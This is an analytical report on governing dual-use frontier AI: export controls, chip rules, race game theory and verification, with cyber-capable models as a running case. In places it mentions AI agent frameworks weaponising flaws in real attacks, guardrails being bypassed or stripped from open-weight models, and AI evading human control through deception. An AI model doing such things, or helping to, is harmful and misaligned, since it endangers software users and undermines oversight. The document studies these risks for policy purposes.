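# Governing dual-use frontier AI under commercial and strategic competition

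## What makes frontier AI dual-use, and who governs it

Dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Examples include uranium enrichment, encryption, satellites and precision machine tools. Since the start of the Cold War, governments have tried to allow ordinary trade in such goods while preventing rivals and criminals from putting them to dangerous uses. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability of their time, now pose the same problem, as do the chips used to train them. Private companies build the models and sell access to the public, other businesses and governments. Companies and states therefore share the work of governing them, often without agreeing on who decides.

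The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, defines dual-use items in its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, these items have civil applications as well as terrorism, military or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. An item qualifies based on what it can do, even if nobody intends harm with it.

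### One capability, two kinds of user

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as take over the computer. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to patch them and attackers to exploit them, but most of the work is the same.

Defensive and offensive work overlap beyond the search for flaws. After an ordinary scanner flags suspicious code, someone has to establish whether the flaw is real, which often means building an exploit. OpenAI released a model specialised in this work, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. PCQuest's *GPT-6 Cyber shows how AI is changing vulnerability research* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the open-source operating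 system Linux. The Linux exploits require some prior access to the machine, so they don't provide a way in from the internet, but a thief could still run the same exploit that a maintainer uses as proof of a flaw.

Defenders and attackers do different work after finding a flaw. A defender must write a patch, test it and get users to install it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a software industry convention in which finders wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. An attacker who finds the flaw independently in that time doesn't have to wait for a patch or for disclosure.

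In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. This offers a test of whether such models help defenders or attackers. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. So giving defenders a head start does not seem to have helped attackers. It is less clear whether it hindered them, since they exploited as many flaws as before. The study also cannot show what would happen if everyone got such a model at the same time.

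Google's threat researchers report that state-backed hacking groups and criminals increasingly use generative AI, including frameworks in which several AI agents work through the stages of an intrusion (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). The work no longer takes much skill, either. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described how he used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites run. He reported the flaw, but someone else might have sold it.

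Google's industry-wide figures are less encouraging than Mosk's. Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October, and the number of vulnerabilities under attack followed a similar trend, according to ITPro's *New cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. Both results can be true because Mosk studied a few large firms with privileged access, while Google counted vulnerabilities across the industry.

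### Why a model is harder to sort than a machine tool

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. The US government held that the machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. The sale caused a scandal, but it was easy to classify because officials could tell what the machines did, how many were sold and who bought them.

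Frontier models do badly on three of the criteria that states consider when they draw up export control lists: whether they can specify an item clearly and objectively, whether they can control its export in practice, and whether a refused buyer could get a comparable item elsewhere (foreign availability).

Frontier AI is hard to specify in a regulation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that a single model can support scientific research, software development, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning for millions of users at once. A regulator can write a propeller mill's measurable precision into a rule, but no comparable number separates a model that debugs a payroll system from one that breaks into it, because the same model can do both.

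Export is also complicated. A developer can keep the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) on servers at home and sell access over the internet, so that customers abroad use the model without the weights leaving the country. BIS had long held that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and issued three advisory opinions saying so between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Or the developer can publish the weights, making the model open-weight, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Copies then cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them, so a single release can supply every buyer who was refused an export license.

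Knowing who the customer is helps less than it used to, because banks, hospitals and armies run much of the same software, and a firm that secures it serves all of them. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. Within two hours the model had found him a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. OpenAI could not predict from his licence what he would do next.

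Another difference from older cases is that OpenAI, a private firm, was doing the checking. States built the first reactors and spy satellites and knew how they worked, but private firms lead in AI. Reddie argues that these firms are becoming responsible for monitoring users, judging intent and intervening against misuse, even though their commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

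The US government did once try to write a specification. An executive order of October 2023, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels);
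- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it applies across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health and safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. That clause was sensible, since users find ways around safeguards and can remove them entirely from an open-weight model.

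But a regulator cannot see a capability before somebody tests for it, so the order used training compute as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers play the adversary. The reporting duty did not require a licence or forbid a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The order's definition no longer applies, but it still fairly describes what worries governments.

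### Three aims

Those who govern dual-use AI want to sell and deploy it, to keep an advantage over rivals, and to prevent harm. Any two of these aims can conflict or align.

Toshiba Machine made money from its sale, but according to the US, the sale also gave the Soviet navy quieter submarines. US controls on advanced AI chips, the subject of a new rule in November 2026, raise the same conflict between commerce and strategic advantage, with far more money at stake. The drafters of the 2023 order expected the two to be compatible, at least in the home market, because competition among American developers would help the country lead.

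Commercial and safety interests conflicted in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, apparently because there was a way to get around their guardrails. The company replied that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. But caution can also help a company commercially. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of what it could do in an attack. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement a publicity play that had worked, which may be true without making the danger any less real.

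Advantage and safety are the hardest pair to separate. Guarding model weights against theft serves both, since the same security keeps the model from criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services. When access is restricted, the two can conflict. Mosk concludes that Glasswing's limited release opened a gap in software security between firms in different countries. A strategist may welcome that gap, but it leaves anyone who runs the less secure software worse off, wherever they live. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic has since admitted organisations outside the United States and intends to admit more.

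### The instruments

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, or access to it, goes to certain foreigners. The exporter first looks up the item on the US Commerce Control List. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out the list's ten broad categories, which run from nuclear items (0) through computers (4) to propulsion and space vehicles (9). A letter within each category marks the type of item, so the code 4E091 means a technology (E) in the computer category (4). That code covers the weights of certain advanced AI models, under a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce. The exporter then checks the destination, the use and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants or refuses licences, has since 1997 published an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals who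 need a licence for items that others in the same country can buy without one.

Export control lists work badly when other countries will sell what one country refuses, so states have tried to agree on common lists. From 1949 the United States and its allies did this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. It was an informal body, with 17 members by its end, and any member could veto another's export. Enforcement was weak, and European members complained that the United States held up their deals while letting similar American ones through. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. They agree by consensus on a munitions list and a dual-use list, but each state applies the lists through its own law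 and decides which sales to permit. Every six months they report their arms transfers, and their transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods. A WTO publication describes the arrangement's decisions as politically binding, meaning that no court enforces them. Because the lists require consensus, any member can block a change. When Russia blocked proposals in 2022 and 2023, several members wrote matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment into national law instead.

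The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement more quickly through an "is informed" letter than by adding an item to a control list. It writes privately to one company to say that a named item now needs a licence, without public notice or consultation. The duty begins on receipt, and under the Federal Register's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), the company must halt even a shipment already in transit until it has the licence. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic took this form, which Mayer Brown's lawyers consider a novel use of the power. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted it on 30 June. The letters are attractive because they are fast, but other companies learn little about what requires a licence.

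A government agency that buys AI can write conditions into the procurement contract, and the seller can insist on its own terms of use. If they cannot agree, either may refuse the deal, though a large buyer has other means of pressure. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute with the company, and that Anthropic sued.

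In a pre-release review, a government or outside body tests a model before customers receive it. The developer gives the testers early access, and they try to elicit dangerous capabilities and break the safeguards. What happens after testing depends on the law that governs the review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in the United States, so the findings there are advisory unless officials use another legal power.

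Companies also govern themselves through safety frameworks, which are published rules that set the protections a model must have, given its dangerous capabilities, before further training or release. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework and restricted the model to approved customers. The usual objection to such frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the process and wants the revenue. Their advantage is that developers can revise them as quickly as models change.

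Treaties with inspection are the most demanding instrument. States accept a limit and let inspectors verify it on site, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. No treaty of this kind covers AI models. Inspectors can weigh uranium and account for it, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied without changing the original.

### What to ask of each case

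Four questions help compare the histories of these instruments across sectors. The first is what each party wanted from the rule. A ministry, a chipmaker and a security researcher may back one rule for three reasons, and their coalition can break up when prices or governments change. The second is whether the rule controlled an object, a copy, access to a service or a kind of customer. The third is what harm the rule did and to whom, whether through lost sales, slower research or security flaws that went unfixed for longer. The fourth is whether competitors then settled on a shared standard, which is a rule on testing, safeguards or supply that all of them follow by agreement or by law. They may instead race, each cutting its own safeguards for fear that a rival will otherwise get ahead.

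## Why competition might lead to racing or to shared standards

Two competitors who both know that haste is dangerous may still both hurry, but in other circumstances they will slow down, sometimes without talking to each other. A small game with made-up numbers helps explain the difference.

### A game with two firms

Two firms are each about to release a model. Each can be careful, which means testing it fully, or fast, which means skipping some of the tests. If both are careful, they split the market and earn 5 each. If both are fast, they also split it and earn 5 each, before any accidents. If only one is fast, it reaches customers first and earns 7, and the careful firm earns 1. Each fast firm adds a 10% chance of an accident, which costs both firms L, perhaps because customers lose faith in the whole industry. A firm's expected earnings are then:

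| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 5 | 1 − 0.1L |
| Firm is fast | 7 − 0.1L | 5 − 0.2L |

The firm's best choice in each column is the one with the larger entry. Against a careful rival, speed is better if 7 − 0.1L is more than 5, which means L is below 20. Against a fast rival, speed is better if 5 − 0.2L is more than 1 − 0.1L, which means L is below 40.

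When L is below 20, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by being fast whatever the other does, but both earn less than if neither were fast. At L = 10, each earns 3 instead of 5.

When L is between 20 and 40, each firm does best to match the other. At L = 30, a firm with a careful rival earns 5 by being careful and 4 by being fast. With a fast rival, it loses 2 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Both firms would rather be careful together, but each needs assurance that the other will be careful, because a firm that expects a fast rival will be fast too. At L = 30, a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful, but at L = 24 it needs to be more than 80% sure.

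Above 40, care is the best choice regardless, and nobody needs an agreement.

L includes only the firms' own losses. If an accident harms only outsiders, L is zero and both firms race. Liability law can correct this by charging the firm at fault an amount X for the harm to outsiders. The thresholds of 20 and 40 then apply to L + X, so with L at 15 and X at 30 both firms are careful. This works only if a court can trace the accident to the firm and the firm can afford to pay, which is doubtful for a very large disaster.

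Verification changes what each firm believes about the other. When L is between 20 and 40, that may be enough to make both firms careful. When L is below 20, verification only helps if combined with a penalty, because a firm that learns its rival is careful still earns more by being fast. At L = 10, a fine of a little over 1 for being fast makes care the best reply to a careful rival, and a fine of more than 3 makes care the best choice whatever the rival does.

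A larger prize for coming first does the most damage. If the payoff of 7 rises to 10, a firm gains by being fast against a careful rival until L reaches 50. There is then no range in which reassurance alone would work. When L is below 40, both firms race, and when it is between 40 and 50, each wants to be the only fast one. The prize has this effect even if it isn't real, as long as the firms believe in it.

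Firms can also avoid a race if they interact repeatedly. At L = 10, a firm that stops cooperating gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. That threat is weak if people expect the race to end soon with a permanent winner, which is how many people talk about advanced AI.

### Leaders and laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race with one winner and no second round. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability decides the race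 and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier. Gain and cost balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

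| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, but it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

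Knowledge about capability is dangerous here, which is surprising because verification helped in the two-firm game. The two results are consistent because verification is about precautions. A firm could let outsiders inspect its safeguards without revealing how far ahead it is, though in practice inspectors would probably learn that too.

Nobody in this model can wait until the technology is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, added that option. Two states gain knowledge of a technology at random over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1. The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge.

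Whether a laggard deploys before its technology is safe depends on enmity multiplied by how well its cruder technology works. If the product is high, the laggard deploys early because it can't bear to lose and has a decent chance of winning. Catching up makes it more cautious, so in this case the race is safer when the two sides are level. If the product is moderate, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger comes when it catches up. If the product is very low, neither side deploys until the technology is safe. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

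In the model, safety research can also backfire. In one worked example with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on waiting, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. So research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because it would tempt both sides to deploy their most powerful version. This matters less between bitter enemies, who may be deploying it anyway.

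Neither paper tests its model against data, and nobody knows how to measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect and when it reverses.

### Whether rivals can check on each other

Firms fear losing sales, but states also fear attack. In the security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm in turn, and all of them can end up worse off even though nobody planned a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard to do with software for finding vulnerabilities, because both defenders and attackers can use it.

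Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into armed forces and the economy. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, they need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is deeply built into both, inspectors will see a great deal besides what they came to inspect, so the host will want to keep them out.

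Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit tonnage without inspectors. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are separate from the rest of the economy, so states could let inspectors in without exposing much else. By the 1970s, military satellites were hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and satellites were not separate from the rest of the economy. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they place AI in it.

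They are probably right about a general treaty limiting military AI. But their own cases include a way around the problem, which is to regulate something narrow and visible. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covered only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than a stockpile. Their theory is also about arms control between states, so it has little bearing on rules that a government applies to its own companies or that sellers apply to their customers.

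Companies that want access to the same market can end up following common rules without having to inspect one another. David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995) explained how a large, rich market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. His best-known example is California, whose limits on car emissions were tougher than those of other American states. Carmakers didn't want to lose Californian buyers, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose the same rules elsewhere and some reason to support them, since the rules would burden competitors who had not yet paid.

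One market's standards can spread to others only if that market is too valuable for companies to give up and making two versions of a product costs more than making one that meets the standards. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, because a developer that sells access over the internet can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on in another. Market access also gives no leverage over a military that builds its own system.

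### Three policies

Some policymakers and executives argue that a lead gives a developer time for safety work, since it can spend a few months on testing only if no rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this view. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between developers, up to full safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries.

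The main objection is that a leader can use its lead to get further ahead instead. Companies also drop commitments when they become inconvenient, as Google did with its 2018 pledge not to use its AI for weapons. Defenders of the policy can reply that leaders do sometimes spend the time on safety, and that they don't need much of it. Project Glasswing is an example, but the company chose to do it, so the argument for a lead depends on who holds it.

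Another policy is to deny rivals the inputs and sell to everyone else. Its supporters focus on advanced chips because few companies can make them, and a government can stop a physical shipment in a way that it can't stop a file. Sales to friendly countries pay for further research. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, which gives the policy some support. Some supporters also hope that an isolated rival will eventually accept the terms everyone else has accepted.

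The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US efforts to hold China back have already failed. It puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without explaining the figure, and notes that China retaliated by restricting critical minerals. Its more important argument is that worldwide guardrails need China's participation, and that China won't help write them while the United States is trying to hold it back. It also warns that a government which believes its rival is about to win might attack data centres, or move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made.

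Supporters can answer that a policy may slow a rival without stopping it. The essay itself quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic saying that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. But Stafford and colleagues' model should worry supporters too. It implies that denial is safe if it leaves the rival hopelessly behind, but that a rival left angry and only somewhat behind is the most likely to gamble.

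The remaining policy is to agree on common limits. When L is below 20, both firms in the game are better off under a rule that binds them both, and they can see this without liking or trusting each other. The usual objection is that the other side will cheat. According to Abiri, American officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it.

Shared standards could start with limits that need little inspection or that sellers can enforce. Suppliers of nuclear technology, for example, came to attach common conditions to their exports. China also already regulates its AI companies. Since 2023 it has required security assessments of some generative AI services before their release, and Abiri cites a report that one of these assessments delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. But the rules mostly protect the Chinese state's control over content,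 and Beijing dropped a broad licensing requirement that was in the draft. That China regulates AI for its own reasons does not mean it has agreed to a limit that helps its rival.

### Whether giving up regulation buys security

Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than anything oversight could achieve. This belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that oversight slows developers down, and that the security gained by coming first outweighs the vulnerability created by careless deployment.

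His evidence on leads is good but dated. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. But a test stops measuring a lead once both sides score near the top, and votes on chat answers don't show who is ahead in cyber operations. He also cites DeepSeek's training cost of $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he concedes that the full development cost was probably much higher.

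Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. He concludes that controls may strengthen the competition, but he doesn't say whether these companies were sellers or the buyers they could no longer supply. If they were sellers, the study helps the case for controls, because it contradicts the Cairo Review's complaint that lost sales hurt research.

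If AI capabilities spread within months, any lead will be short, which is a good reason not to sacrifice safety for one. But American regulation can't contain those capabilities for long either. Fast diffusion therefore favours common rules over one country regulating alone, although common rules are the hardest to get.

I find his evidence on delay less convincing.

The British financial regulator's "sandbox", where firms try out new products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40%. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both figures compare a better review with a worse one, so neither shows that a review is faster than no review, which is what a developer in a race would want to know. Firms that completed the sandbox tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their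 peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with.

Abiri admits that bad regulation can be expensive, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law, as an example. His Chinese example also weakens his argument, because a six-month delay is long in a field where, by his own account, leads last for months. But most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, so such delays are not inevitable. The evidence supports only the modest claim that a government can make oversight quick if it pays for enough competent reviewers and tells developers in advance what they must show.

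His last argument is that racing makes everyone less secure, first through disinformation and cyberattacks, then through easier access to biological weapons, and eventually through AI systems that nobody controls. In the two-firm game, this would mean that L is very large. But if L were above 40 and both sides knew it, they would already be careful. They aren't, which suggests that they think the danger is smaller, that they think the prize is bigger, or that they expect someone else to bear the harm. Each explanation calls for a different remedy: better evidence about the danger, less talk of a decisive victory, or liability, respectively.

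### Predictions for the cases

These arguments lead to predictions that the histories of AI and older technologies can support or contradict:

- Competitors should adopt common rules when one firm's accident would hurt them all, and cut corners when the harm falls on outsiders who can't make them pay. A voluntary standard that survived price competition, even though strangers bore most of the risk, would count against this.
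- A country that restricts exports alone should come under pressure to relax when refused buyers can get something comparable elsewhere. Restrictions should last longer when there are few suppliers and they agree.
- Developers should keep expensive safety promises while they are comfortably ahead, and weaken them as rivals catch up. If they weaken them while their lead is growing, competition is probably not the main reason.
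- A hostile laggard with usable technology should release it sooner, and with fewer precautions, than one that is far behind or on better terms with the leader.
- A large customer or market should raise standards elsewhere only if sellers can't cheaply make a separate version for it.
- Rival states should find it easier to agree on narrow, visible matters than on limits that require inspections. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, predicts a similar split, with technical standards advancing among commercial developers while military programmes continue to race in secret. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into military AI laboratories would contradict both predictions.

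## US controls on advanced AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which are designed by Nvidia, an American company, and manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese one. To keep frontier AI from China, American officials started with these chips, which are easier to stop at a border than a file of model weights. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened its chip rules, written a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and halted and then allowed sales of a chip Nvidia made for China. In November 2026, it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent rather than own.

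### Total processing performance

Since 2023, the rules have used total processing performance (TPP) to separate chips for training AI from chips for playing games. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiplication and addition counts as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

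Manufacturers already count both operations in the speeds they publish, so in practice one multiplies the published speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. (Nvidia's specification sheet also prints a speed twice as high, but the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros, and the formula leaves that shortcut out.)

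The November 2026 rule applies when the combined TPP of all the chips in question exceeds 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* similarly puts the number at roughly 760. With Nvidia's newer B200, it takes only about 330 chips.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
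| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | Licence required since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | Made to fit the 2022 rule; licence required since 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Made to fit the 2023 rule; licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
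| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | No general opening |

TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, both of which matter a great deal. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory.

### Chips made to fit the rules

In August 2022 BIS sent "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences to export their best AI chips to China. On 7 October it replaced the letters with a public rule, which also covered chipmaking equipment. BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military planning and carry out surveillance.

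The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had high processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower data exchange but the same processing speed. The A800, based on the A100, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model with the widely cited $6 million training cost, on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to export to China when Nvidia sold them.

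The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Smaller chips also needed a licence if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, which stopped designers from avoiding the rule by splitting a large chip into several small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then produced the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below a further threshold of 2,400.

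The 2023 rule also required suppliers to get a licence to ship advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not mention renting computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, because data centres there could apparently rent computing power to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the chips.

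### The rule that nobody enforced

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into tiers. About 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out, and everyone else faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Bureau said its aim was to spread American AI through "secure ecosystems".

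Companies had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

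BIS promised to replace the Diffusion Rule but did not produce a replacement for eighteen months. The rule had also moved older requirements to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether those requirements still applied. As late as mid-2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were located (Holland & Knight, 2026).

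### The H20 and the government's share

For about a year and a half, Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed one, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The letter described the chip by its memory and link speeds, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement took effect. It wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s.

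In July the administration reversed itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

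The revenue share was legally questionable because the export control statute forbids BIS from charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales whose danger it was supposed to judge. The government collected little from it. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security backdoors, which the company denied building, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

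### The H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the sales revenue going to the US government. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation in January. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, BIS would now consider each application on its merits, rather than presume refusal, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time BIS seems to have written the rule to fit the chip.

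The Federal Register (2026) notice sets out the conditions exporters had to meet. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States. The exporter had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that production for China would not take factory capacity from them, and that the recipient had adequate security. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, which also brought them into the country so the government could collect its 25% as a tariff.

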